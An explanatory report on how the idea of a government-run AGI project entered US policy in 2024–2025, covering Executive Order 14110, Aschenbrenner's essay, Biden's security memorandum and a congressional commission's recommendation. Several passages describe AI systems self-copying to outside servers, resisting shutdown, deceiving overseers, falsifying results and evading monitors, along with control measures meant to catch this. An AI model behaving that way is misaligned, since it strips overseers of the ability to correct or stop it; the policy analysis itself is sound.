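# The national AGI project idea in US policy, 2024–2025

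## The terms, the Manhattan Project as a model, and US policy before June 2024

A national AGI project is a program that a government directs or largely funds with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In the United States, the idea drew wide attention in June 2024, when an essay predicted that the government would end up building AGI through something like the Manhattan Project, which made the atomic bomb. By November 2025, a congressional commission had recommended such a program, a president had backed a private $500 billion buildout of AI data centers, and two federal initiatives had used the language of a race or of the Manhattan Project. The proposals differ in who would build what, who would pay for it, and how much thought their drafters gave to the risk that people might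 lose control of AGI, a problem the atomic bomb did not pose.

### The terms

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, has nearly the same definition of AGI. A single system that could draft a legal brief, debug a database and design a chemistry experiment about as well as the people who do those jobs would be a candidate, but researchers have no agreed test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which covers systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The military reading is therefore about as old as the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. OpenAI, the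 company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and journalists reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test of at least $100 billion in profits. A program manager would have very different criteria for completing a project depending on which definition applied.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. It would, for example, outdo the leading mathematicians at mathematics and the leading virologists at virology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the term as more useful than "AGI". It argues that a system could become a national security concern even if it does not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car, and that policy should therefore focus on specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert virology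 or fully autonomous AI research.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment in which this failed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that worked throughout training but wasn't the one the researchers intended.

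Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The usual hypothetical example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code, with little or no human oversight) that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied code to new servers after researchers presented the code as the model's own and gave it the opportunity to copy it.

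There is no agreed threshold for how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Apollo Research, a group that studies these risks, grades the events. In its scheme, as summarised in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), "deviation" causes harm below the level of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of AI research and other safety-critical industries found no common, workable definition.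 An official who promises to address loss of control may therefore mean little more than a chatbot that gets around a guardrail.

Experts also disagree about whether the severe versions are likely. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is on the sceptical side, finding "weak plausibility", but it still recommends continued monitoring and research.

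Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, such as a terrorist group using a model to work on a pathogen. The race framing is the claim that the United States must reach advanced AI before China, and that policy should be judged by whether it helps the country do so. For example, someone using the race framing might oppose even a good mandatory safety test because it would delay American companies by three months without delaying Chinese ones.

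### Four separate worries

"AI safety" and "AI security" can each refer to any of four concerns, and a policy can address one without addressing the other three.

Theft means that an outsider copies a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Misuse means that a model does what a malicious user asks. In both cases the model may be working perfectly. Unreliability means that the model fails without anyone intending harm. Chatbots have given lawyers precedents that do not exist, and in one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A person who notices such an error can correct it or switch the system off. Loss of control means that people can no longer do either.

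These risks need different remedies. Guards, vetted staff and sealed networks make theft harder but do little about a model that has learned the wrong goal. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens helps prevent misuse, but anyone who steals the weights can remove many such safeguards. Better training reduces a model's mistakes, but it may also make a misaligned model better at getting around its overseers.

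Government bodies focus on different AI risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compares the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with South Korea's AI safety institute. CAISI, a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the South Korean institute's mandate includes loss of control.

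### The Manhattan Project as a policy model

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 with one goal, an atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) summarizes its history. Scientists had worried since 1939 that Germany might be building such a weapon. President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District under General Leslie Groves. Because nobody knew which method of making the fuel would work, the Army pursued two at once: uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium production at Hanford, Washington. A separate laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb.

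Private companies built and ran much of the project under Army direction. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors; Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge. In September 1942 Groves got the War Production Board's permission to use its top priority rating, AAA, which let him claim scarce materials ahead of other war work. The modern equivalent is the DX rating, the highest priority in the US defense contracting system, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before others.

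The War Department also kept the project secret from Congress, which funded it. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the department what amounted to a blank check, although by Groves's account they knew nothing about the project.

The first estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost $2.2 billion through 1946 (about $22 billion in 2008 dollars), some fifteen times the estimate. In its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the Congressional Research Service. The same share of 2024 GDP, which was about $29 trillion, would be nearly $120 billion in one year.

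The Service wrote its comparison because politicians kept calling for a Manhattan Project for energy, and its reasons for doubting that analogy mostly apply to AI too. The bomb project responded to a military threat, had a single clear goal, and served the government as its only customer. Energy research had several conflicting goals and was meant for private buyers. AGI looks more like energy in its goals and its customers. People could argue for years over whether a given system is AGI, whereas a test settles whether you have a bomb, and the companies that build the most capable models sell them to the public. AGI is closer to the bomb project in having a threat to respond to, with the race with China in the place of Germany in 1942. That may be part of why advocates of a national project emphasize that race so heavily.

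Army direction and secrecy are measures against theft, and they also limit who can misuse the product, but the Manhattan Project model has no safeguards against loss of control. Groves did not need them, because a bomb does not pursue goals or resist correction. An AI project that copied his organisation would have to add them.

Four questions separate the later documents from one another:

1. Do the drafters name AGI as a goal?
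2. Who builds the system, and who runs it?
3. Do the drafters invoke a race with China?
4. What do they write about loss of control, and is any step conditional on keeping control?

### The race before 2024

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 members that Congress had created, delivered its final report. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China," and they took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, called it a modest down payment, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending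 to follow. They cited as a precedent the Interstate Highway System, to which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956.

The NSCAI commissioners had in mind a milder race than the one that came later. They thought the United States could compete without ending joint research with China or cutting off all technology trade, Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says that no historical reference fits AI comfortably and that the AI race is unlike the race to the moon.

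NSCAI's *AI in Context* described the systems of the day as having "narrow and deep competencies". More general AI was a direction for research, and AGI was not the goal. Schmidt and Work wanted the government to partner with US companies to build AI. In their letter, they warned of disinformation, cyberattacks, AI-guided weapons and surveillance by authoritarian states, all of which involve people using AI. They did not mention a system escaping its operators' control.

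### Evasion of human control in order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for large, broadly trained models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful automated cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model belonged in the category even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing the dangerous ability.

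That clause is the starting point for loss of control in this history, and what it supported was a duty to report. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense, to require continuing reports from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to do so. They had to disclose:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats;
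- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous behaviors), and what the company had done in response.

Until the Secretary wrote a more exact rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

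The text touches on all four worries. The protection of weights addresses theft, and the weapons tests address misuse. Reliability appears in the reporting section's stated purpose, to ensure "safe, reliable, and effective AI". The evasion clause and one of the listed tests, on whether a model could replicate itself, address loss of control.

The part on control still required little. Until federal guidance on testing arrived, companies had to report results on the listed subjects only from tests they had already chosen to run, and those subjects did not include deception, which is central to the evasion clause. More important for the fourth question, the reporting section made nothing conditional on the results. A company whose tests showed that its model could replicate itself had to report that result and any safety measures it had taken in response, but it could keep training the model.

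The order defines the models it covers by size and dangerous capabilities, and the definition does not mention AGI. It leaves building these models to companies. The opening section says the rapid advance of AI "compels the United States to lead in this moment", but it does not name a rival.

### What each kind of document can do

The commission's report and Biden's order differed in legal force, as do the later documents. A commission can only recommend, so the 2021 NSCAI report supplied draft bills and executive orders for Congress and the president to adopt, as its preface explains. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it must rest on power that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president, which is why Biden needed the Defense Production Act to reach private companies. The next president can also cancel it, as President Trump did with order 14110 on January 20,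 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An action plan is a published list of what an administration wants its agencies to do, and it takes effect only through later orders, rules and budgets. A statute must pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. It can bind companies and authorise spending, and it stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, unless Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

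Congress had passed no statute on loss of control by the spring of 2024. That May, after months of closed meetings, a bipartisan Senate working group published its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). According to *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, a figure it took from the 2021 commission, and made few calls for explicit guardrails. The roadmap's recommendations were not binding on Senate committees.

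## June to October 2024: the proposal for a government AGI project reaches Washington

On June 4, 2024, about three weeks after the Senate roadmap came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays predicting that the US government would take charge of building AGI. He was in his early twenties and had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had fired him in April. According to a 2025 Fortune profile, the company's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner said the real reason was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", and OpenAI disputed that. He returns to both security and control in the essays, where he writes that he thinks China will steal the technology and that nobody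 yet knows how to control it.

### From a forecast about 2027 to a government project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the trend in AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", a combination of the computing power used in training and improvements in the algorithms. About four years of such growth separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, two OpenAI models that he likens to a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He thinks another jump of that size would bring systems that can do an AI researcher's job, so he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The step from compute to ability is shaky, because it relies on an impression of how much more capable the models became, which is harder to measure than the number of chips, and assumes that ability will keep rising with compute in the same way. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published that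 August on the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) made the more general complaint that the 2027 date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner next argues, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, that AGI would automate AI research. He puts algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, over ten years. He estimates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that they could make those ten years of progress in one. He considers this estimate conservative because it assumes only a tenfold speedup from roughly a millionfold increase in research effort.

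Aschenbrenner takes seriously the objection that AI research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and automated researchers would have no more chips than human ones. He answers that they would waste less. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if more researchers would speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading labs. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling version of the counterargument. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay progress by a couple of years. On this reasoning, he expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

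In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would then bring a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could work on weapons. He compares a lead of one to three years with the gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. The coalition, whose technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a country with superintelligence might be able to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. The Gulf War is decent evidence of what a technological gap does once an army has the equipment, but much weaker evidence that a country could turn a two-year research lead into equipment in time. For that, he relies on a further forecast about robot factories.

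Aschenbrenner argued that China could still catch up by building faster and by stealing. It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. *Lock Down the Labs* describes two targets for theft: model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the next generation of models. A thief who got the weights of an automated AI researcher could start automating AI research at once. Aschenbrenner expected key secrets to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to them, with almost no background checks. He guessed that Google DeepMind had the best security of the labs, yet it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states.

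The security chapter makes a good case that the labs were careless, but its evidence that companies could never fix this is weaker. It relies largely on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program, if theft were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%.

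Aschenbrenner concludes that there will be a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which he calls "The Project". He imagines a joint venture of cloud providers, AI labs and the government, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to nationalization. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This is close to how DuPont ran Hanford. He differs from Groves on secrecy, since he wants Congress to know about the project, appropriate trillions of dollars for it, and perhaps confirm its leading officials.

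Aschenbrenner expects the government to act suddenly once AI frightens people in Washington, for example when a model helps a novice make a bioweapon or when investigators find Chinese spies in a lab. He compares this to March 2020, when officials who had played down COVID for weeks suddenly shut the country down and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

### Which steps are forecasts and which are value judgements

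Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, and most of his argument is. AGI by 2027, a decade of research in a year, the military advantage, the thefts and the government's reaction are all forecasts that events could prove wrong. A reader could accept all these forecasts and still not want The Project.

His recommendation depends on several value judgements. He holds that elected governments, not a company's chief executive or a nonprofit's board, should command the most powerful weapons. He thinks it would be far better for the United States and its allies to get superintelligence first than for the Chinese Communist Party to do so, and he accepts large risks of accident to avoid the second outcome. Someone who weighed those risks differently might use the same forecasts to argue for a pause or a treaty.

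Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because he forecasts that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Either side could then win by secretly breaking the agreement, so he thinks no agreement would hold and calls the hope for one "fanciful". He also thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

### Alignment, speed and the value of a lead

Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter, *Superalignment*, to loss of control. He thinks people can solve the alignment problem, and he worries more about war and new weapons than about a misaligned superintelligence. But he says plainly that nobody had solved it yet, and his explanation starts with how developers steered the chatbots of 2024.

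AI developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a rater can't tell whether the code hides a back door, so the developer doesn't know whether to reward or penalize it.

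The danger grows when developers train a model by trial and error on long tasks. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model that learns to run a business for profit. Lying, fraud and seeking power can all make money, so training may reinforce them. Developers would want to add constraints such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law", but they had no reliable way to do this for a system too clever to check. In a mild failure, an automated researcher might falsify a result. At the other extreme, he thinks AI systems running much of the military could conspire to cut humans out altogether.

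His optimism rests on a two-stage plan. Researchers would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using a mixture of methods such as AI assistants that point out suspicious lines of code to a human checker and tools that detect lying from a model's internal activity. They would then use those systems to align the next, smarter ones. He and his OpenAI colleagues had tested a small version of the first stage by having a weak model, GPT-2, supervise a stronger one, GPT-4, in place of a human supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its full ability. The result is mildly encouraging, but the test did not involve a strong model trying to deceive its supervisor, which is the case he fears most.

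Rapid progress would make all this worse. If AI progress were gradual, developers would see small failures first and fix their methods. If systems went from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in under a year, RLHF would become useless within that year, and the first failure anyone noticed might be a catastrophe. Early AGIs might reason in English, which a person can read for signs of scheming, but a decade's worth of redesign in months would probably replace that with something unreadable. The people in charge would also be taking the systems' own advice on whether those systems were safe.

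Aschenbrenner saw locking down the labs as a safety measure as well as a way to win, because a developer with a two-year lead over China could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or move much of its computing power to alignment. A developer with only a two-month lead would almost certainly press on. He also argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for safety rules.

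Aschenbrenner's argument has a gap, because a lead over China only helps if officials use the extra time for safety work. He imagines officials with ambiguous safety tests and an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights, but leaves open whether they should delay the next training run by three months. He also expects the same visible leaps and trillion-dollar data centers that alarm Washington to alarm Beijing. If he is right, an American crash project might shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work, and he doesn't really address this.

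### The safety conditions

The conditions that Aschenbrenner attaches to building superintelligence are scattered over several chapters. Most come from *Superalignment*, and together they are the baseline for the later documents:

1. **Confidence before each step.** Developers need "extremely high confidence" in their alignment methods before every further tenfold increase toward superintelligence.
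2. **Computing power for alignment.** They must be willing to give a large share of it to automated alignment research during the intelligence explosion.
3. **Measurements and red lines.** They need trustworthy ways to detect misalignment and clear limits, such as a rule that a model's reasoning must stay readable.
4. **Containment.** The systems run on computers with no connection to outside networks, and several people must approve sensitive actions.
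5. **Monitoring.** Weaker but more trusted models watch the stronger ones, perhaps with as much computing power as the models they watch.
6. **Limits on abilities and training.** Developers strip out knowledge of biology and chemistry where they can, put off the riskiest kinds of trial-and-error training, and never train a model against the tools that monitor it.
7. **Gradual release.** They relax these protections only as their confidence grows, and use the systems for research in isolation before putting them in the field.
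8. **A serious chain of command.** Leaders treat approval of each new generation like a decision to launch a military operation, and they accept costly delays.

The first condition makes progress depend on keeping control. Biden's 2023 order had no similar condition. But Aschenbrenner assigns nobody to enforce the conditions. He writes that developers should drop the limits on training only "if absolutely necessary", but during a race, the people racing would decide what is necessary. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle these decisions well, but he thinks startups would handle them worse.

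### Readers and endorsements

The essay quickly reached readers outside San Francisco. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a digest published on June 23, repeated his warning about leaks to China and his claim that superintelligence would be the country's most important defense project. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter and a White House adviser in his first term, praised the essay on social media in September. Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials shared the essay, but did not name any of them.

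These links differ greatly in quality. Ivanka Trump's public post shows that someone close to a future president had come across the argument and liked it, but not that she passed it on to him or that he acted on it. The claim about officials is plausible, but nobody outside Fortune can check it.

Around the time he published the essay, Aschenbrenner also launched an investment fund that bet on companies likely to gain from AI. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Several former colleagues told Fortune that they disliked the fund or his stoking of a race with China. The fund is a reason to read his forecasts with some care, although someone who believed them would presumably invest the same way.

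In *Parting Thoughts*, he summarizes the essay in three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". A busy official could easily take away only the first two.

### "Manhattan Projects" in the draft order

In July 2024, allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order on AI that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The Washington Post, which had seen a copy, described the draft in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024). The draft included a section titled "Make America First in AI". It would also order an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect systems from foreign adversaries.

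A person familiar with the effort told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had taken part. The institute's spokeswoman said the document was not its official position and called it one of thousands of policy ideas it receives. Trump's campaign replied only with a link to an old statement that nothing counted as policy unless it came from Trump or an authorized member of his campaign.

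The drafters' wording is closer to Aschenbrenner's than their plan is. He predicted a single project to build AGI, while the drafters wanted several projects for military technology. The Post's reporters did not mention AGI, Aschenbrenner or loss of control. Biden had required companies to report their test results to the government, whereas the drafters would have had industry-led bodies evaluate models. One of the drafters may have read Aschenbrenner's essay, which had been out for about six weeks, but American politicians had long used "Manhattan Project" for other research programs they wanted, including energy programs.

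### The Senate roadmap and the companies

The Senate working group's May 2024 roadmap has a short passage on AGI. The senators encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and build a policy framework on that analysis. They did not propose a government project. The passage matters here mostly because it put AGI on a list of Senate business before Aschenbrenner had published anything about The Project.

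Tech investors and startups complained that Biden's executive order on AI burdened innovation, and in July the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Trump attended a fundraiser at the home of the investor David Sacks, and on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts he said that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI would need more energy to compete with China. The Washington Post noted that Anduril, Palantir and Scale, which already had Pentagon contracts, stood to gain from more military spending on AI, and that their key executives had supported Trump.

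This is fairly good evidence that the industry was directly presenting AI to Trump as a race, but it is no evidence that companies wanted the government to run AGI development. According to the Post's reporting, they were asking for fewer rules, more electricity and more contracts. It would have been strange for their investors to lobby for merging the labs under the Pentagon.

### The October 2024 memorandum

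On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of instructions to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the think tank CSIS.

Biden's memorandum uses the language of a race, though more mildly than Aschenbrenner does. Biden warned that if the government did not move with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also made foreign operations against American AI companies a top-tier priority for intelligence collection, and told agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information, according to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum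 on AI*. These security measures are the part closest to *Situational Awareness*, but Biden was offering private companies help against spies while leaving them in charge of building the models.

The AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) was responsible for testing. Under provisions quoted by the Center for Health Security (2024), a research group that works on biological threats, the Commerce Department would be the government's main point of contact with private AI developers and would facilitate "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" of frontier models. The institute had 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two such models, as FedScoop also reported.

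The institute was to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with these dangerous abilities. The last item is close to the automated AI research that Aschenbrenner's whole forecast depends on.

This test was an improvement on the 2023 reporting rules for addressing loss of control, because someone in government would examine the models. But it would still measure what a model can do, not whether it would deceive its developers or resist correction while pursuing a goal they never intended. The word "malicious" describes such behavior poorly.

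Companies could decline to take part. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, Biden directed the institute to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, which could still release the model. The 180 days ran until late April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

### Did the essay influence policy?

The Senate roadmap came out before *Situational Awareness*, so the essay did not prompt it. The essay almost certainly did not prompt the memorandum either, because Biden had called for the memorandum in section 4.8 of his October 2023 order, seven months before the essay. The same order already required companies to report how they protected their model weights. Officials were still writing the memorandum when the essay came out, so the essay may have affected its emphasis on spies, though no public document shows that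 it did.

The race framing also predates the essay. Schmidt and Work had used it in 2021, and Aschenbrenner praises the export controls that the Biden administration had already put on advanced chips. People were also already worried about stolen secrets. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading the American labs' research every night. A longtime specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom" inside the leading labs and packaged it well. Officials who talked to those labs could have picked up the same ideas without reading the essay. The Energy Department also proposed its own AI program in 2024.

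*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what such a project would have to defend against, links on a single page to Aschenbrenner's essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the 2024 report in which a congressional commission recommended an AGI program. The links show that by 2025 people working on the subject were treating the three as one story, but they don't show that the commissioners got their idea from Aschenbrenner.

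A better test for copying is whether the government adopted the essay's less common ideas, such as the merger of the labs, the coalition of democracies, or the rule about high confidence before each step. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the commentator Philipp Dubach checked the essay against events up to May 2026. He found that most of the technical forecasts he examined were on track or had come true, but most of the political prescriptions had not been followed: the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, there was no coordinated coalition, and export controls had become looser. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this could change, but it is not what you'd expect if the government had been working from Aschenbrenner's plan.

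Aschenbrenner's own prediction complicates the test. He expected Washington to adopt this view by itself as AI became more impressive and China more threatening. If officials then started talking about a Manhattan Project, he might have persuaded them, or he might only have predicted correctly. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement raised a third possibility, complaining to Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

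Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, described a weaker kind of influence that seems more believable. When he first read the essay, he thought some general would read it and decide to act. By 2025 he was worried that people in Washington who wanted to speed up AI at any cost would use it to support their case, whatever Aschenbrenner believed. Such people would have little interest in the eight conditions. Neither Biden's memorandum nor the Post's account of the draft order includes anything like the first condition, that developers should be highly confident in their alignment methods before they take the next step.

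## November 2024: a congressional commission recommends an AGI program

On November 19, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a program to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners selected as the most important. The AGI program is listed first among the ten, followed by a proposal to end the duty exemption for imported packages worth less than $800.

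### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Trump's allies had drafted an order in the summer of 2024 for several "Manhattan Projects" in military technology, but the commission proposed a single program aimed at AGI.

The commission's definition of AGI is inconsistent. It says AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the usual meaning, but adds that AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A system that only matched competent professionals would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so Congress would have no way to tell whether it had got what it paid for. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology,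 quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass".

The commissioners also gave no budget, deadline or lead agency, and did not say who would own the finished system or decide how to use it. Their recommendation involves private companies, as the original Manhattan Project did, but provides for no one to direct the work as General Leslie Groves did.

The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others", and to fund those contracts. They also asked Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

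### How the contracts would work

Congress normally funds federal agencies one year at a time. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit to buying up to about five years' worth of something, although Congress still appropriates the money annually. If Congress stops funding the contract, the agency cancels it and owes the supplier a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling both sides agreed to at the start. The Pentagon has bought submarines and fighter jets this way. It needs specific approval from Congress for the largest contracts, which is presumably why the commissioners asked for "broad" authority.

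A multiyear government contract would appeal to an AI company because a large data center costs billions of dollars and takes years to pay off. A bank might not lend much against a one-year order for computing time, but it would probably lend a good deal against a five-year order from the US government. The company could then start building before it had any other customers.

The government could also have used such contracts to keep control. An agency might agree to pay for a company's next training run only after outside testers had checked the current model for deception. The Pentagon already buys some weapons in stages and can hold back the next stage if a test goes badly. The commissioners did not suggest anything similar. Without such a clause, the cancellation charge would discourage caution, because an official would have to pay it to stop a dangerous project.

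### How the DX rating would work

The rating applies to suppliers. Suppose a contractor building a data center for the program needs 20 large transformers and marks the order DX. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the transformer manufacturer must normally accept the order, must answer within ten working days, and can't charge more than it would charge an ordinary customer for the same thing. It must deliver on time even if that delays a city utility that ordered a year earlier. The manufacturer then puts the same rating on its own orders for steel and copper wire, and its suppliers do the same with theirs.

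The commissioners were asking Congress to order the Secretary of Defense to use a power he already had. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the DX rating to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq, which let the manufacturers get armor steel and tires ahead of other buyers.

The trucks were one product with a short list of scarce parts, while "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover chips, transformers, gas turbines, fiber-optic cable and cooling pumps. DX orders do not outrank one another, so if all of a supplier's orders are rated DX, the rating does little to help it decide what to ship first. The data centers would also compete with missile programs that hold the same rating.

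A DX rating cannot create factories or bind foreign companies. TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. The US government could require Nvidia, an American company that designs such chips, to fill the program's orders before those of Meta or Amazon, but it could not require TSMC to make more chips. In the short run, the rating would mostly determine which American buyers got the existing chips. That might matter a lot if the government wanted one project to get far ahead of the others, but it would help less if the aim was to give the whole country more computing power than China.

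Both requests are about speed. Neither comes with anything like the safety conditions in Aschenbrenner's essay.

### How the proposal got into the report

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and send it to Congress. This is a fairly strong signal because congressional leaders of both parties appoint the members. But the vote was on the whole report, so a commissioner who cared mainly about Taiwan or unsafe imports could have voted for it without thinking hard about AGI.

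The commission held six public hearings that year and heard 59 expert witnesses. The hearing closest to this subject, held in February 2024, was titled "Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition". Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, of the research organization RAND, testified about how the Chinese military might use generative AI for online influence operations. His RAND colleague Edward Parker testified about Chinese quantum technology. Both topics were reasonable for a commission on China but only distantly related to a crash program to build AGI.

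The idea could have arrived later and from elsewhere. *Situational Awareness* came out in June, and USCC says its report is current as of October 11. The commissioners were therefore finishing their text before Biden signed his October 24 memorandum on AI and national security, and before the presidential election.

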